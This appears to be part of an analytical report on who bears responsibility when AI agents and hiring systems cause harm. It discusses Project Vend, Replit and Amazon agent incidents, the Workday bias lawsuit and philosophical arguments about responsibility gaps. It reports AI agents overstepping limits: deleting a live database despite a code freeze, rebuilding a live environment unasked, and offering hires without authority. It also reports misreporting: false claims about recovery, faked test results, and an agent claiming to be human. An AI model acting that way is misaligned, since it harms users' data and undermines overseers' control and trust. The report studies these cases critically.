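In 2025 the AI company Anthropic let a version of its language model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes in unusual detail what the company decided and what it left to the agent. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, was told to make a profit from popular products and warned that it would be bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, keep notes, message customers and change prices at the checkout. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, restocked the shelves and played the part of the wholesaler.

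Claudius chose the stock and prices, and it lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them and offered a 25% discount to staff, who made up almost all of its customers. After one employee pointed this out, Claudius announced an end to discount codes but was offering them again within days. For a time it also told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist.

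Nobody at Anthropic chose any of these losses, though the company could trace some of them to its own choices. It suspected that training Claude to be a helpful assistant had made the agent too ready to grant requests. It had also given the agent poor tools for keeping track of customers. But Anthropic could not establish what led Claudius, over two days, to claim to be a person in a blue blazer who would deliver products by hand.

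Anthropic's follow-up, *Project Vend* (2025), covers a second phase with newer models and better tools. The inventory system now always showed what each item had cost, and Anthropic told the agent to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. However, Anthropic had changed several things at once, and its employees were tiring of pressing for discounts, so it is hard to tell how much each change helped.

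Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second AI agent with the title of CEO. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of items given away halved. But the manager approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, which also reduced the shop's revenue.

The manager ran on the same model as Claudius, and Anthropic found that it had many of the same weaknesses. If two independent checkers each miss 10% of errors, only 1% get past both, but if they miss the same errors, 10% still do. A company that uses one agent to supervise another may therefore gain much less than it expects.

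One incident shows the limits of controlling payments. Anthropic gave Claudius no means of paying suppliers, so a person had to make every purchase. An engineer still got both agents to agree to a contract that fixed the price of 400 pounds of onions for the following January at $260 in total. The manager cancelled the plan after another employee warned the agents that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. The approval step covered only payments, and parties can agree to a contract before anyone pays. Companies may have to answer for what their software tells people, as Air Canada did in 2024 over its chatbot's wrong advice on fares.

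Claudius also began negotiating with an employee to guard the shop for $10 an hour, although it had no authority to hire anyone and the offer was below California's minimum wage. The experiment is weak evidence of how often such things would happen in ordinary business, because the stakes in an office shop were low and the customers were deliberately looking for weaknesses. Andon Labs raised the stakes in April 2026 by opening a boutique in San Francisco with an AI agent as shopkeeper, a budget of $100,000 and a three-year lease.

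### Deleted databases

Replit sells a platform where people build software by instructing an AI agent. In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying it out when the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the live system, and had told the agent not to proceed without human approval.

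The agent then falsely told Lemkin that restoring the earlier version of the database would not work, but he recovered the data manually. According to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, the agent also reportedly produced fake data and test results. When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had panicked. That is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation without a reliable record of what led to its earlier output.

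The code freeze was only an instruction, and the agent was still technically able to delete the data. Afterwards, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced an automatic separation of the development and live databases. According to Tom's Hardware, Masad said this would prevent such deletions "categorically". Replit also began work on a mode in which the agent can only plan.

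Lemkin had depended on Replit for these safeguards, much as an employer that advertises on Facebook depends on Meta. A fault is also much easier to locate here than in the case of the hiring system that passed its tests. Software developers ordinarily kept test data apart from live data long before AI agents existed, so Replit could have recognized the value of this precaution without foreseeing this particular deletion.

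A similar failure reportedly occurred at Amazon in December 2025. According to *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026), an engineer's AI coding tool, Kiro, was supposed to fix a defect in a service that shows cloud customers their costs. It deleted and rebuilt the live environment without asking anyone, and customers in mainland China lost the service for 13 hours. Amazon blamed "user error" because the engineer's permissions were too broad. The company required two people to approve such changes, but it had not extended this rule to AI agents. The paper takes these details from an incident database and a blog, so the case is less well documented than Replit's.

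Medsker and Virmani object that Amazon held a person responsible for a failure no human could have prevented. They are right that nobody could have stepped in once the agent was working at that speed. But someone could have prevented the outage earlier by narrowing the permissions or extending the approval rule, as their own recommendations imply. That person may not have been the engineer, since an employee who inherits permissions from default settings has a much better excuse than the managers who chose the defaults.

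Krook argues that an agent is an actor rather than a mere tool, and that its unpredictability can leave nobody responsible. Medsker and Virmani, by contrast, think calling agents autonomous distracts from the people who trained them, set their permissions and put them to work. Their view seems closer to the truth in the Replit and Amazon cases, since a known precaution would probably have stopped the deletions.

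### The Accountability Horizon

*The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, April 2026) presents a mathematical argument that no set of precautions can keep responsibility complete once AI agents act independently enough. It models a group of people and AI agents as points, with an arrow from one member to another if the first one's output influences the second. Its theorem concerns mixed loops, which are chains of arrows that return to their starting point and include at least one person and one AI agent. For example, one model may suggest a diagnosis to a second model, which recommends a treatment to a physician, whose response changes what the first model suggests.

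Each AI agent gets one score for how often it acts outside what its human supervisor would approve, and another for how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. Both scores range from 0 to 1, and their product is the agent's compound autonomy. In the hospital example, the two models have compound autonomies of 0.30 × 0.85 = 0.255 and 0.25 × 0.70 = 0.175. The theorem uses the lowest compound autonomy among the agents in mixed loops, which here is 0.175.

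Tibebu and Shemtaga set four conditions for dividing responsibility among individuals. Attributability means that only those who made a causal difference to an outcome can bear responsibility for it. The foreseeability bound limits each individual's share to the probability that the individual could have assigned to the outcome beforehand. Non-vacuity requires at least one individual to bear more than a trivial share, and completeness requires the shares to add up to 100%.

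The theorem gives a threshold, which the paper calls the Accountability Horizon:

threshold = 1 − 1/n

Here n is the number of members in the smallest mixed loop. Above the threshold, no division of responsibility can satisfy all four conditions.

Suppose the smallest mixed loop in a trading firm has three members, and its lowest compound autonomy is 0.70, just above the threshold of about 0.67 for a loop of that size. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that certain outcomes depend only on the members of the loop, and that none of the three could have given such an outcome a probability above 30% (1 − 0.70). The foreseeability bound therefore caps each member's share of responsibility at 30%. The three shares add up to at most 90%, but completeness requires them to total 100%, so nobody is responsible for at least 10%. Audits after the event cannot assign this remainder to anyone, because they do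 not change what the members could have foreseen.

The threshold is 0.5 for a loop of two members and 0.9 for a loop of ten, because more members can carry more shares. Without a mixed loop, the theorem does not apply at any level of autonomy. It therefore shows no gap for a hiring system that rejects people without ever responding to a recruiter, although this kind of case led philosophers to worry about a gap.

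The scores in these examples are invented for illustration. Tibebu and Shemtaga generated 3,000 random groups by computer, and all of them fitted the formula. They acknowledge that this checks only the model's internal consistency, not whether it describes real organisations.

The cap on foresight cannot hold in general. Suppose the trading firm sorts the outcomes that depend on the loop into two types, a loss and no loss. At an autonomy of 0.70, the cap would stop a trader from giving either type a probability above 30%, but the two probabilities must add up to 100%. An agent's next move may also be harder to predict than its effect, as when a trader expects an erratic program to lose money one way or another. The four conditions still conflict if everyone in the loop really does have little foresight.

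### Whether a company must accept the conditions

The foreseeability bound gives implausible results even without AI, so a company has good reason to reject it. Suppose someone dumps a chemical into a village well, believing there is a one-in-six chance it will poison people, and it does. The bound would limit that person's responsibility to 17%, even though nobody else was involved. Most people would hold the polluter fully responsible for taking the risk. Managers who release an agent knowing that it might delete customers' data are in a similar position, unless they had a good enough reason to take the risk.

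Completeness is also doubtful, because responsibility need not be a fixed amount that people divide between them. Two managers who agree to hide a defect can each be fully to blame for it. Tibebu and Shemtaga support completeness by citing the legal rule of joint and several liability, under which a victim can recover the full damages from any one of several wrongdoers. But that rule seems to count against completeness, since it makes each wrongdoer answerable for the whole. The shares may also add up to less than 100% when part of the harm was bad luck. If they had to add up to only 50%, the threshold for a loop of three would rise from 0.67 to 0.83.

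Non-vacuity is easier to accept, since a company that split the blame equally among a thousand employees would hardly be holding anyone responsible. But the conflict comes from the other three conditions, so accepting non-vacuity does not commit a company to the theorem's conclusion.

Attributability is a reasonable condition, but the model covers too few people. The proof assumes that nobody outside the loop can change how its members behave, so it leaves out the managers who set an agent's permissions and can switch it off. Those managers' choices mattered most at Amazon and Replit. Once the model includes these managers, they make a causal difference to the outcome, and attributability no longer excludes them.

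The model also leaves out the company itself and includes only individual people and AI agents. Tibebu and Shemtaga concede that the impossibility disappears if it is enough that the group as a whole caused the outcome. That exception could apply to a company only if an organisation can itself bear responsibility. Mihaela Constantinescu and Muel Kaptein have addressed this question for organisations that use language models.

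## How one decision is divided among many people and firms

When an employer buys a hiring system, the supplier's engineers choose the training data, the employer's managers choose the settings, and a recruiter may see only the applicants the system has not screened out. If a rejection wrongs someone, each of these people can point to a part of the process that somebody else controlled.

### The problem of many hands

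The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this difficulty in a 1980 article on public officials. He argued that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the results. Thompson rejected two common answers. Blaming whoever is at the top can mean blaming a minister who had no way of knowing about the decision, and blaming everyone involved treats a clerk who objected like the official who gave the order. He would instead judge each official separately, asking whether that person contributed to the outcome and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses them.

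Mark Bovens applied the idea to companies and other large organisations in *The Quest for Responsibility* (1998). He described the paradox that the more people share responsibility for something, the less each of them seems to bear. Ten managers who jointly approve a bad system may each feel only slightly to blame, although the harm is as great as if one had approved it alone.

### Who controls and knows what

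When a company buys a hiring system from a supplier, knowledge as well as control is split between the two. The customer is the deployer, the company that uses the system to make its decisions. In the table, the data team, product manager and executive work for the supplier, but a company that builds its own system has people in much the same roles.

| Party | Controls | Usually knows | Often does not know |
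|---|---|---|---|
| Data team | Which past records train the model | Gaps and errors in those records | Which employers will use the model, and for which jobs |
| Product manager | What the model predicts and which tests it must pass | Test results and customers' requests | How the model scores people unlike those in the tests |
| Executive | Budget, deadlines and the decision to sell | Summaries of the test results | Problems that the summaries leave out |
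| Supplier, as a company | Updates and contract terms for all customers | Which customers use which features | Applicants' race or age, and how customers use the scores |
| Customer company (deployer) | Whether to use the system, and with what settings | Its own jobs, applicants and hires | How the model produces a score, and how it performs elsewhere |
| Recruiter | Whom to interview among the applicants shown | The files they open | Whom the system has already screened out |
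| Auditor | Which checks to run and whether to certify | Results for the groups and data checked | Results for very small groups, and later changes |

The party that can change the model is seldom the one that sees the applicants. For example, Workday, the supplier that job applicants are suing in California, can see which customers have switched on its AI features, and it stores their applicants' data. However, its contracts bar it from looking at confidential personal data without a court order, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025).

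Contracts like these can hide a disparity from everyone. A customer might interview 16 of its 200 applicants over forty and 20 of its 200 younger ones. A difference at least that large would occur by chance about half the time, so the customer has little reason to worry. If 100 customers had the same figures, they would together have interviewed 1,600 of 20,000 older applicants and 2,000 of 20,000 younger ones, a difference that would almost never occur by chance. Only the supplier is in a position to add up the figures, but it may not know the applicants' ages.

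An auditor may also miss a disparity, as in Schmidt's recruitment case. Sellers reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (2026) that Stanford researchers have found the same weakness in overall bias audits.

### Hidden fault and no fault

Dividing a decision among many people can hide the fact that one of them is at fault. Suppose a tester at the supplier finds that the model selects women at 70% of the rate of men, and deletes the result to meet a deadline. The product manager, the customer and the auditor then all act in good faith on the remaining results. The tester is plainly to blame, and an old email or a backup of the test could prove it.

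In other cases, even a complete record of the project may not identify anyone at fault. Suppose a model selects women at 95% of the rate of men. The data team drops the oldest records, the product manager changes what the model predicts, and the customer raises the cut-off. Each has a sensible reason, and each change multiplies the ratio by 0.92. Any one change lowers the ratio to 0.87, and any two lower it to just over 0.80, so every change passes the four-fifths test when its author checks it alone or with one other. All three together lower it to 0.74, which fails.

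Cases of the second kind are probably rarer than they look, because somebody could have tested the finished system. If the customer was supposed to test it and didn't, the customer is at fault. If nobody was assigned to test it, the executives who divided up the work may be at fault for leaving that out. The disparity is nobody's fault only if someone competent tested the whole system and had no good reason to test further, as in Schmidt's recruitment case.

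A rejected applicant cannot tell these situations apart, because the email and the denials are the same in each. A company that keeps poor records can therefore make a hidden fault look like an accident.

### The case against Workday

Derek Mobley sued Workday in February 2023. No court has found that Workday's tools discriminate, and Workday denies that they do. The rulings so far concern which claims can go ahead and who can join them.

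Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that used Workday's software and had been rejected every time. He argued that Workday was in effect an employment agency, and US discrimination law covers employment agencies as well as employers. Workday replied that it only provided software. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint in January 2024 but let Mobley amend it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces these laws, then filed a brief supporting the idea that an AI supplier could be directly liable, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026).

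The amended complaint succeeded on a different argument, that Workday was an agent of employers. US discrimination laws define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer, meaning someone who acts on its behalf. In July 2024 Lin ruled that a supplier can be such an agent if employers have handed it work they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants. In the same order, she rejected the employment-agency argument because Mobley had not shown that Workday finds candidates for employers (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, 2024).

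Lin gave a spreadsheet as an example of software that falls outside the rule. If an employer uses one to sort applicants by date of birth and removes everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because its program has no part in deciding whom to hire. Workday's tools, if they work as Mobley alleges, do take part, by recommending some applicants and rejecting others.

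She also asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical supplier that knowingly sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, to employers who don't know it does this. The lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin concluded that without liability for agents, apparently nobody would be liable for it, and she called this "the very gap" that the rule on agents exists to close.

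That gap is different from the gap in moral responsibility that worries philosophers. The supplier in Lin's example knows exactly what the tool does and is clearly to blame, but on Workday's reading, the law would reach only the employers, who are innocent. A court can close this legal gap by extending the law to the party at fault, but that doesn't help in the cases that worry philosophers, where no party is at fault.

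Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination. Mobley had argued that Workday was aware of its tools' effects, but under US law awareness of an effect is not enough to show intent. She let his disparate impact claims proceed. Disparate impact means that a practice looks neutral but falls more heavily on a protected group. Such claims do not require anyone to have meant harm, so they suit cases in which many people each contributed a little.

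A judge at that stage assumes that the alleged facts are true, and Mobley's evidence was weak. One employer rejected him at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. That suggests automation but is little evidence of discrimination by race or age. His run of rejections is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) cites figures from the plaintiffs that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application had the same independent chance, about one person in 2,700 would make 100 applications without an offer. Among millions of applicants, some would have such a run through bad luck, and people with weaker applications would have it much more often.

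### From one applicant to thousands

In May 2025 Lin let Mobley invite others to join his age claim in a collective action, a group lawsuit that people must choose to enter. The group covers people aged forty or over who have applied for jobs since September 2020 and whom Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend. The certification was preliminary, so the plaintiffs only had to make a plausible case that they were in a similar position. Its main effect was that other applicants would get a notice about the lawsuit.

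Workday objected that it does not recommend anyone. Lin pointed to the company's description of Candidate Skills Match, which compares an applicant's skills with a job advert and reports the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". She thought a "low" rating could count as denying a recommendation. Workday also warned that the group might include hundreds of millions of people, since employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software. Lin replied that the scale of the alleged discrimination was no reason to keep applicants from hearing about the case.

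In July 2025 she extended the group to people scored by another product, HiredScore. Workday had objected that it acquired HiredScore later and that the product used different algorithms. A supplier may therefore be selling a system that another company's engineers designed.

In June 2026 Lin allowed claims under California's discrimination law, even though some of the applicants lived elsewhere, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. Workday argued that its liability should depend on whether its customers were liable. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026) reports that Lin instead held that the company would answer for its own part in the screening. Her approach resembles Thompson's, since it judges one contributor's actions without first deciding whether the others are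 guilty. She also let one plaintiff argue that the tools treat signs such as medical leave as stand-ins for disability, but dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it.

Earlier that month, Lin had ruled that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data, as Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports. Workday told HR Dive that it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups. The company may be right, but the applicants cannot check its results. In July, Lin also refused to let Workday immediately appeal her ruling that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under federal age-discrimination law.

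### What Workday and the applicants dispute

In September 2026, the plaintiffs asked to turn their other claims into a class action covering Black applicants, women, people over forty and people with disabilities. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked Judge Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. It called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday argued that two different companies built the three features at issue, that each customer switches them on and configures them, and that the customer's recruiters and managers then decide whom to reject.

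The plaintiffs argue that employers have handed part of the decision to Workday. They cite its website, which advertised software that moves candidates forward or "automatically" disposes of them. They also allege that Workday trains its AI on data about employers' existing staff, that the AI therefore favors similar people, and that this flaw affects applicants across many employers. Workday disputes the allegation about training.

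Each side describes a different part of the process. Customers control whether to use a score, and Workday controls how it is calculated. If recruiters open every file and treat the label "low" as one factor among several, Workday's description of itself is fair. If they open only the files marked "strong", everyone else is in effect rejected because of the label. Recruiters' use of the labels may differ from one customer to another, which is partly why Workday says the court would have to examine its role job by job.

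Workday's best evidence also has a weakness. The plaintiffs' statements describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. That makes it harder to blame the features for a particular rejection. But people who join a lawsuit about rejections will mostly describe rejections, and most applications fail anyway. To find out whether the features make a difference, someone would have to compare success rates by age or race at both sets of employers. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data contained no ages, according to Workday, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections.

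Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she grants the one on age, the 15,000 would have to sue individually, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). Few people could afford to sue over one job application, and individual plaintiffs would find it much harder to prove a disparity that shows only in the totals.

### Whether the AI gap is an old problem

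The Workday case has many familiar elements, such as contractors, settings and divided knowledge, so AI may not have created a new problem of responsibility. The philosopher Joan Llorca Albareda (2025) argues in *Uncovering the gap* that it has not, and that the responsibility gap reduces either to the problem of many hands or to the question of whether a collective can be responsible.

The argument starts from the control condition, which AI seems to break. Llorca Albareda's *Uncovering the Gap* (2024), an earlier outline of the paper, then distinguishes three views of AI systems. A system might be a moral agent that can bear responsibility, a moral agent that cannot, or not a moral agent at all. On the last two views, the system cannot take any blame, so all of it has to fall on the people who built, sold and used the system. Dividing the blame among them is the problem of many hands. On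 the first view, something other than an individual human can be responsible, and Llorca Albareda thinks we should understand this as we understand responsible collectives, which on some accounts include companies.

Llorca Albareda blames the confusion on a habit of giving each new technology its own branch of ethics, which makes old problems look new. Even if the reduction holds, AI gives people some new things to be responsible for, namely large, complex databases and the criteria used in training. It also has more impact than other technologies because there are so many systems in so many places.

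In her 2024 ruling, Lin cited a 1982 appeal decision about an outside firm that calculated retirement benefits for an employer, allegedly using mortality tables that led to higher payments for men. The employer had delegated the decision and the firm had applied a formula, so no clerk chose what any particular woman would receive. Companies were therefore dividing up decisions in this way long before they had machine-learning systems, and the court still held the outside firm liable.

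Anyone who read the mortality tables could see that they treated men and women differently. With a learning system, a difference that comes from training may show up only in a test, so the people involved have a better excuse for missing it. Llorca Albareda's point about training criteria covers this change, but the change affects what each contributor can know, whereas the problem of many hands is about how many contributors there are.

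When many employers use the same system, they also repeat its errors. If ten employers each have a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting a good applicant, and their recruiters judge independently, the chance that all ten do so is about six in a million. If all ten rely on one model that gives the applicant the same score every time, the chance is 30%. Real systems fall between these extremes, because employers advertise different jobs and choose different settings. Still, one supplier's mistake can cause many employers to reject the same applicant, which one recruiter's prejudice seldom could.

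In one respect, a learning system makes it easier to measure how much each contributor affected a decision. Engineers who have kept the data and the old versions of a model can undo one change at a time and measure the effect, whereas nobody can rerun last year's committee meeting with one member missing. In the example of the three changes, they might find out in an afternoon how much each had lowered the ratio. Whether an applicant ever learns the result depends on contracts and courts, as the dispute over Workday's bias tests shows.

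The reduction has most trouble with a system that involves only one person. A shop owner might train a small model on public records, test it as carefully as anyone could expect, and let it choose whom to interview. If it rejects a woman because of her race, there is no supplier, manager or recruiter to share the blame, yet the case is as puzzling as Schmidt's. Llorca Albareda could reply that the people whose past decisions fill the records share the responsibility. But they did not know that anyone would use their decisions this way, and a recruiter who learned prejudice from other people is still the one to blame.

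Large companies never face the problem in such a pure form, and for them the reduction is mostly right. Much of what looks like a gap at Workday or its customers may be an ordinary fault that someone with access to the records could trace. The shop owner's case remains, because no division of labour explains it. Responsibility there depends on whether someone who chose to use a system has an excuse if they could not control or foresee its particular decisions.

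## Does loss of control leave nobody responsible?

The case of the shop owner with a small hiring model depends on whether losing control of a decision also removes responsibility for it. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that it can.

### Matthias's argument

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias begins with ordinary machines. An operating manual describes what a machine will do, which passes control of it from the manufacturer to the operator. Even a candle has an unwritten manual, because everyone knows roughly how candles behave. People who burn down their house with a candle are responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

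This arrangement fails with machines that learn. Matthias imagines a lift system in an office tower that keeps adjusting to the building's traffic. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The system has no defect, since a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, and nobody could have predicted or prevented this one. In another example, a robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery, and then runs into a small child.

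The argument has five steps:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts.
2. The manufacturer and operator of a learning machine cannot predict or control some of what it does, because its behaviour depends partly on its data and surroundings.
3. Nobody else can control it for them, because supervising it is impossible or too expensive.
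4. It is therefore unfair to hold anyone responsible for those actions.
5. Society must either stop using such machines or accept a responsibility gap.

Matthias thinks people will not give up learning machines, because simpler programs cannot handle tasks such as traffic control and medical diagnosis. That leaves the responsibility gap, which he wants moral practice and the law to address.

### The argument applied to a careful company

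Schmidt's company relied on tests and an outside certificate before its hiring system rejected a Black woman because of her race and gender. None of its managers could have stopped that rejection, so the control requirement seems to protect them. But the requirement must mean enough control, not complete control. Krook restates the argument for AI agents, pointing out that their users, developers and deployers all lack complete control over them, but a head of personnel never had complete control over recruiters either. *Find the Gap* (Vallor and Vierkant, 2024) calls the control and knowledge conditions a "red herring" in this debate, because evidence from cognitive science shows that people have similar trouble understanding and controlling their own actions.

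A typical hiring model is also more predictable than the lift, because it stays fixed after training while the lift keeps learning in use. The company could test the model on invented applications, but it cannot test every possible applicant, so it has to rely on error rates. Matthias thinks such figures are no help with responsibility, because even if 97% of lifts run close to their best, a particular lift may not.

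Error rates affect what a manager can foresee. Suppose tests show that a system wrongly rejects 1% of well-qualified applicants, and 5,000 such people apply. The managers can expect about 50 wrongful rejections and be almost certain that there will be some, even though they cannot tell in advance who will be wrongly rejected.

The claim that nobody can supervise the machine is weaker for companies than for some of Matthias's other examples, such as a program that looks for lung cancer in rural areas where no experienced pathologist is available. A retailer could employ recruiters to read every file, but it uses a machine instead to save money. That can be a good reason, but somebody made the choice and can be asked to defend it.

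A company also has options besides giving up the system or accepting a gap. It could let the system invite people to interviews but leave all rejections to recruiters, or use it only for jobs that attract too many applications to read. The careful company has mostly chosen to give up direct control. The argument therefore depends on whether that choice makes anyone responsible for what follows.

### The decision to switch the system on

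Calderonio (2025) argues in *The Start Button Problem* that loss of control does leave nobody responsible. He imagines a fully automated car factory that starts work only when a person presses a button. When a part is missing, the robots make a substitute from other parts, and the finished car differs from the design. According to Calderonio, the robots did not decide to do this, because their program allowed for such changes from the start. Unlike a person woken by an alarm clock, who can choose to stay in bed, the factory cannot refuse to run.

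On this view, whoever activates a learning system meets the control condition, because they could have left it off. They also meet the knowledge condition, because they know an unsupervised system may make mistakes. Calderonio applies this to a case from the philosopher Robert Sparrow, in which a commander activates an autonomous weapon and it kills the wrong person. The commander can be blamed even though nobody could have predicted that death.

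One objection is that large models develop abilities that nobody deliberately gave them, so their makers may resemble parents whose children have grown up. Calderonio replies that grown children act without their parents, whereas an AI system always needs someone to activate it and give it an input. Another objection is that a programmer could make a system ignore some instructions at random. He replies that the system would still be following the programmer's choice.

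However, activation alone is a weak basis for blame. The rejection also would not have happened if an employee had not published the job advert, and nobody would blame that employee. Calderonio says it "may be too much" to hold the person who pressed the button entirely responsible for the altered car, since that person could neither foresee nor control the change. He concludes that the argument may narrow the gap without closing it entirely.

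The person who activated a system may also be gone. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that an AI agent may keep running after its owner dies, or that its owner may hide behind anonymous shell companies. Ordinary firms face a milder version of this problem when the manager who approved a system leaves and the successor never reviews it. The successor did not activate the system but is responsible for leaving it on, at least after having had a fair chance to review it.

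The start-button argument is more convincing as a reason to judge the decision to deploy. That decision is negligent if the company should have noticed a serious risk but did not take reasonable care, and reckless if it knew about the risk and went ahead without a good enough reason. Philosophers often compare such cases to drunk driving. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but is still to blame for the crash because they had chosen to drink and drive.

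The comparison only works if the earlier decision was itself wrong. Drinking before driving is wrong whether or not anyone gets hurt, but using a well-tested hiring system may not be wrong. Suppose recruiters would have wrongly rejected 2% of the 5,000 well-qualified applicants. The company then expects about 100 wrongful rejections without the system and 50 with it. It can foresee those 50, but a decision that halves the number of victims is hard to call reckless. It might still be a bad decision if the remaining errors fell mostly on one group, or if applicants had no way to get them corrected.

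Choosing an opaque system raises a similar question about knowledge. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* uses the philosopher Holly Smith's term "benighting act" for culpably putting oneself in a worse position to know something. A hospital that adopts an opaque system may do this, because its doctors can no longer see the basis for a diagnosis. But refusing the system leaves them with human bias and error, and the paper concludes that they will be culpably ignorant of something either way.

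That conclusion seems too harsh. If both options leave people ignorant of something, their ignorance alone doesn't show that they chose badly. A company has a poor excuse for not understanding an opaque model if a readable one works equally well, but a much better excuse if the opaque model makes far fewer errors.

### Accidents that nobody is to blame for

If the careful company did nothing wrong, the rejection may be an accident. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) describes a similar argument by the philosopher Daniel Tigard. On this view, there is no gap if responsibility for the harm leads back to a person. If it doesn't, and the machine can't be responsible either, then nobody is a fitting target for blame, and people are wrong to demand it. Peter Königs, another sceptic, asked in 2022 why a responsibility gap would be a problem.

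Matthias accepts that some harms are nobody's fault. In one of his examples, a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars by remote control. Signals take 20 minutes to arrive, a sandstorm blocks the view, and the vehicle falls into a hole. He says that nobody is responsible and that society bears the cost. He then imagines a vehicle that learns to choose its own route and also falls into a hole, and he counts this as a responsibility gap. The loss is the same in both cases, so he needs to explain why it matters that software chose the route.

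The case of the rejected applicant supports a responsibility gap more strongly than the case of the vehicle in a hole, where nobody was wronged. If a flood had destroyed her application, she would have lost the same chance of an interview without suffering discrimination. Losing it because of her race and gender seems to be a wrong as well as a misfortune, and a wrong normally has a wrongdoer.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, think this reasoning relies on a misleading comparison. People assume that the system's decision calls for as much blame as the same decision by a recruiter would. Since the system cannot respond to moral reasons, they say a young child is a better comparison, and nobody thinks there is a responsibility gap when a young child does harm without being to blame. The company may still be to blame, though. A firm that let a four-year-old choose whom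 to interview would certainly be to blame, because it would have no good reason to trust the child's choices. A careful company has good reason to trust its system if it tested the system well, so whether it is to blame depends on how good those tests were.

They also argue that the idea of a gap contradicts itself:

1. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone.
2. There can be a reason to do something only if it is possible.
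3. So if blame is fitting, it is possible to blame someone.

On one definition, a responsibility gap exists when blame is fitting but there is nobody to blame. This argument rules out that kind of gap, but not the kind Da Silva defines, which requires only a mismatch between theories and firm intuitions. Such a mismatch involves no contradiction, because intuitions can support more blame than anyone deserves. The remaining dispute is over whether to trust the intuitions or the theories.

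*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) calls the gap a "mirage" for a different reason. It argues that because AI systems cannot bear responsibility, all of it stays with the people who design, deploy and operate them, and that using AI even concentrates human responsibility. This doesn't follow, since hail cannot bear responsibility either, and that doesn't make a farmer to blame for a crop that hail ruins. The paper's list of duties is more useful. For example, it makes deployers responsible for the setting in which they use a system, and operators responsible for checking its output.

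### Whom people blame when a machine kills

Intuitions matter to this dispute, and researchers can measure them. Danaher predicted in 2016 that machines would create a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish somebody for a harm but nobody deserves punishment. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (Kneer and Christen, 2024) looked for signs of this gap in the United States, Japan and Germany. The researchers recruited 398 people online and kept 103 Americans, 87 Japanese and 117 Germans after excluding those who failed an attention check, answered too quickly or were not native speakers.

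Kneer and Christen had participants read a story in which a general sends an aircraft to attack an enemy factory, and the pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers, killing them all. They randomly assigned each participant to a version in which the pilot was either an experienced human or an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions". Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how wrong the bombing was and how morally responsible the pilot and the general were.

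Participants judged the bombing about equally wrong whether the pilot was a human or an AI. They held the AI pilot less responsible than the human one, by 0.62 standard deviations in the United States, 0.80 in Japan and 1.22 in Germany. The AI's average responsibility rating was still above the midpoint of the scale in the United States and Germany, and not clearly different from it in Japan. Participants held the general more responsible for sending an AI than for sending a person, by 0.58 to 0.73 standard deviations. When Kneer and Christen averaged the responsibility ratings for pilot and general, they found no significant difference between the two versions in any country.

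People therefore still seem willing to hold somebody responsible when a machine replaces the human pilot. They shift some of the responsibility to the person who sent the machine, but hold that person less responsible than they would have held a human pilot. The evidence about punishment is indirect, because participants judged responsibility, not what should happen to anyone. A war crime is also very different from a rejected job application. The study did not compare a careful general with a careless one, which would be the most useful comparison for a company.

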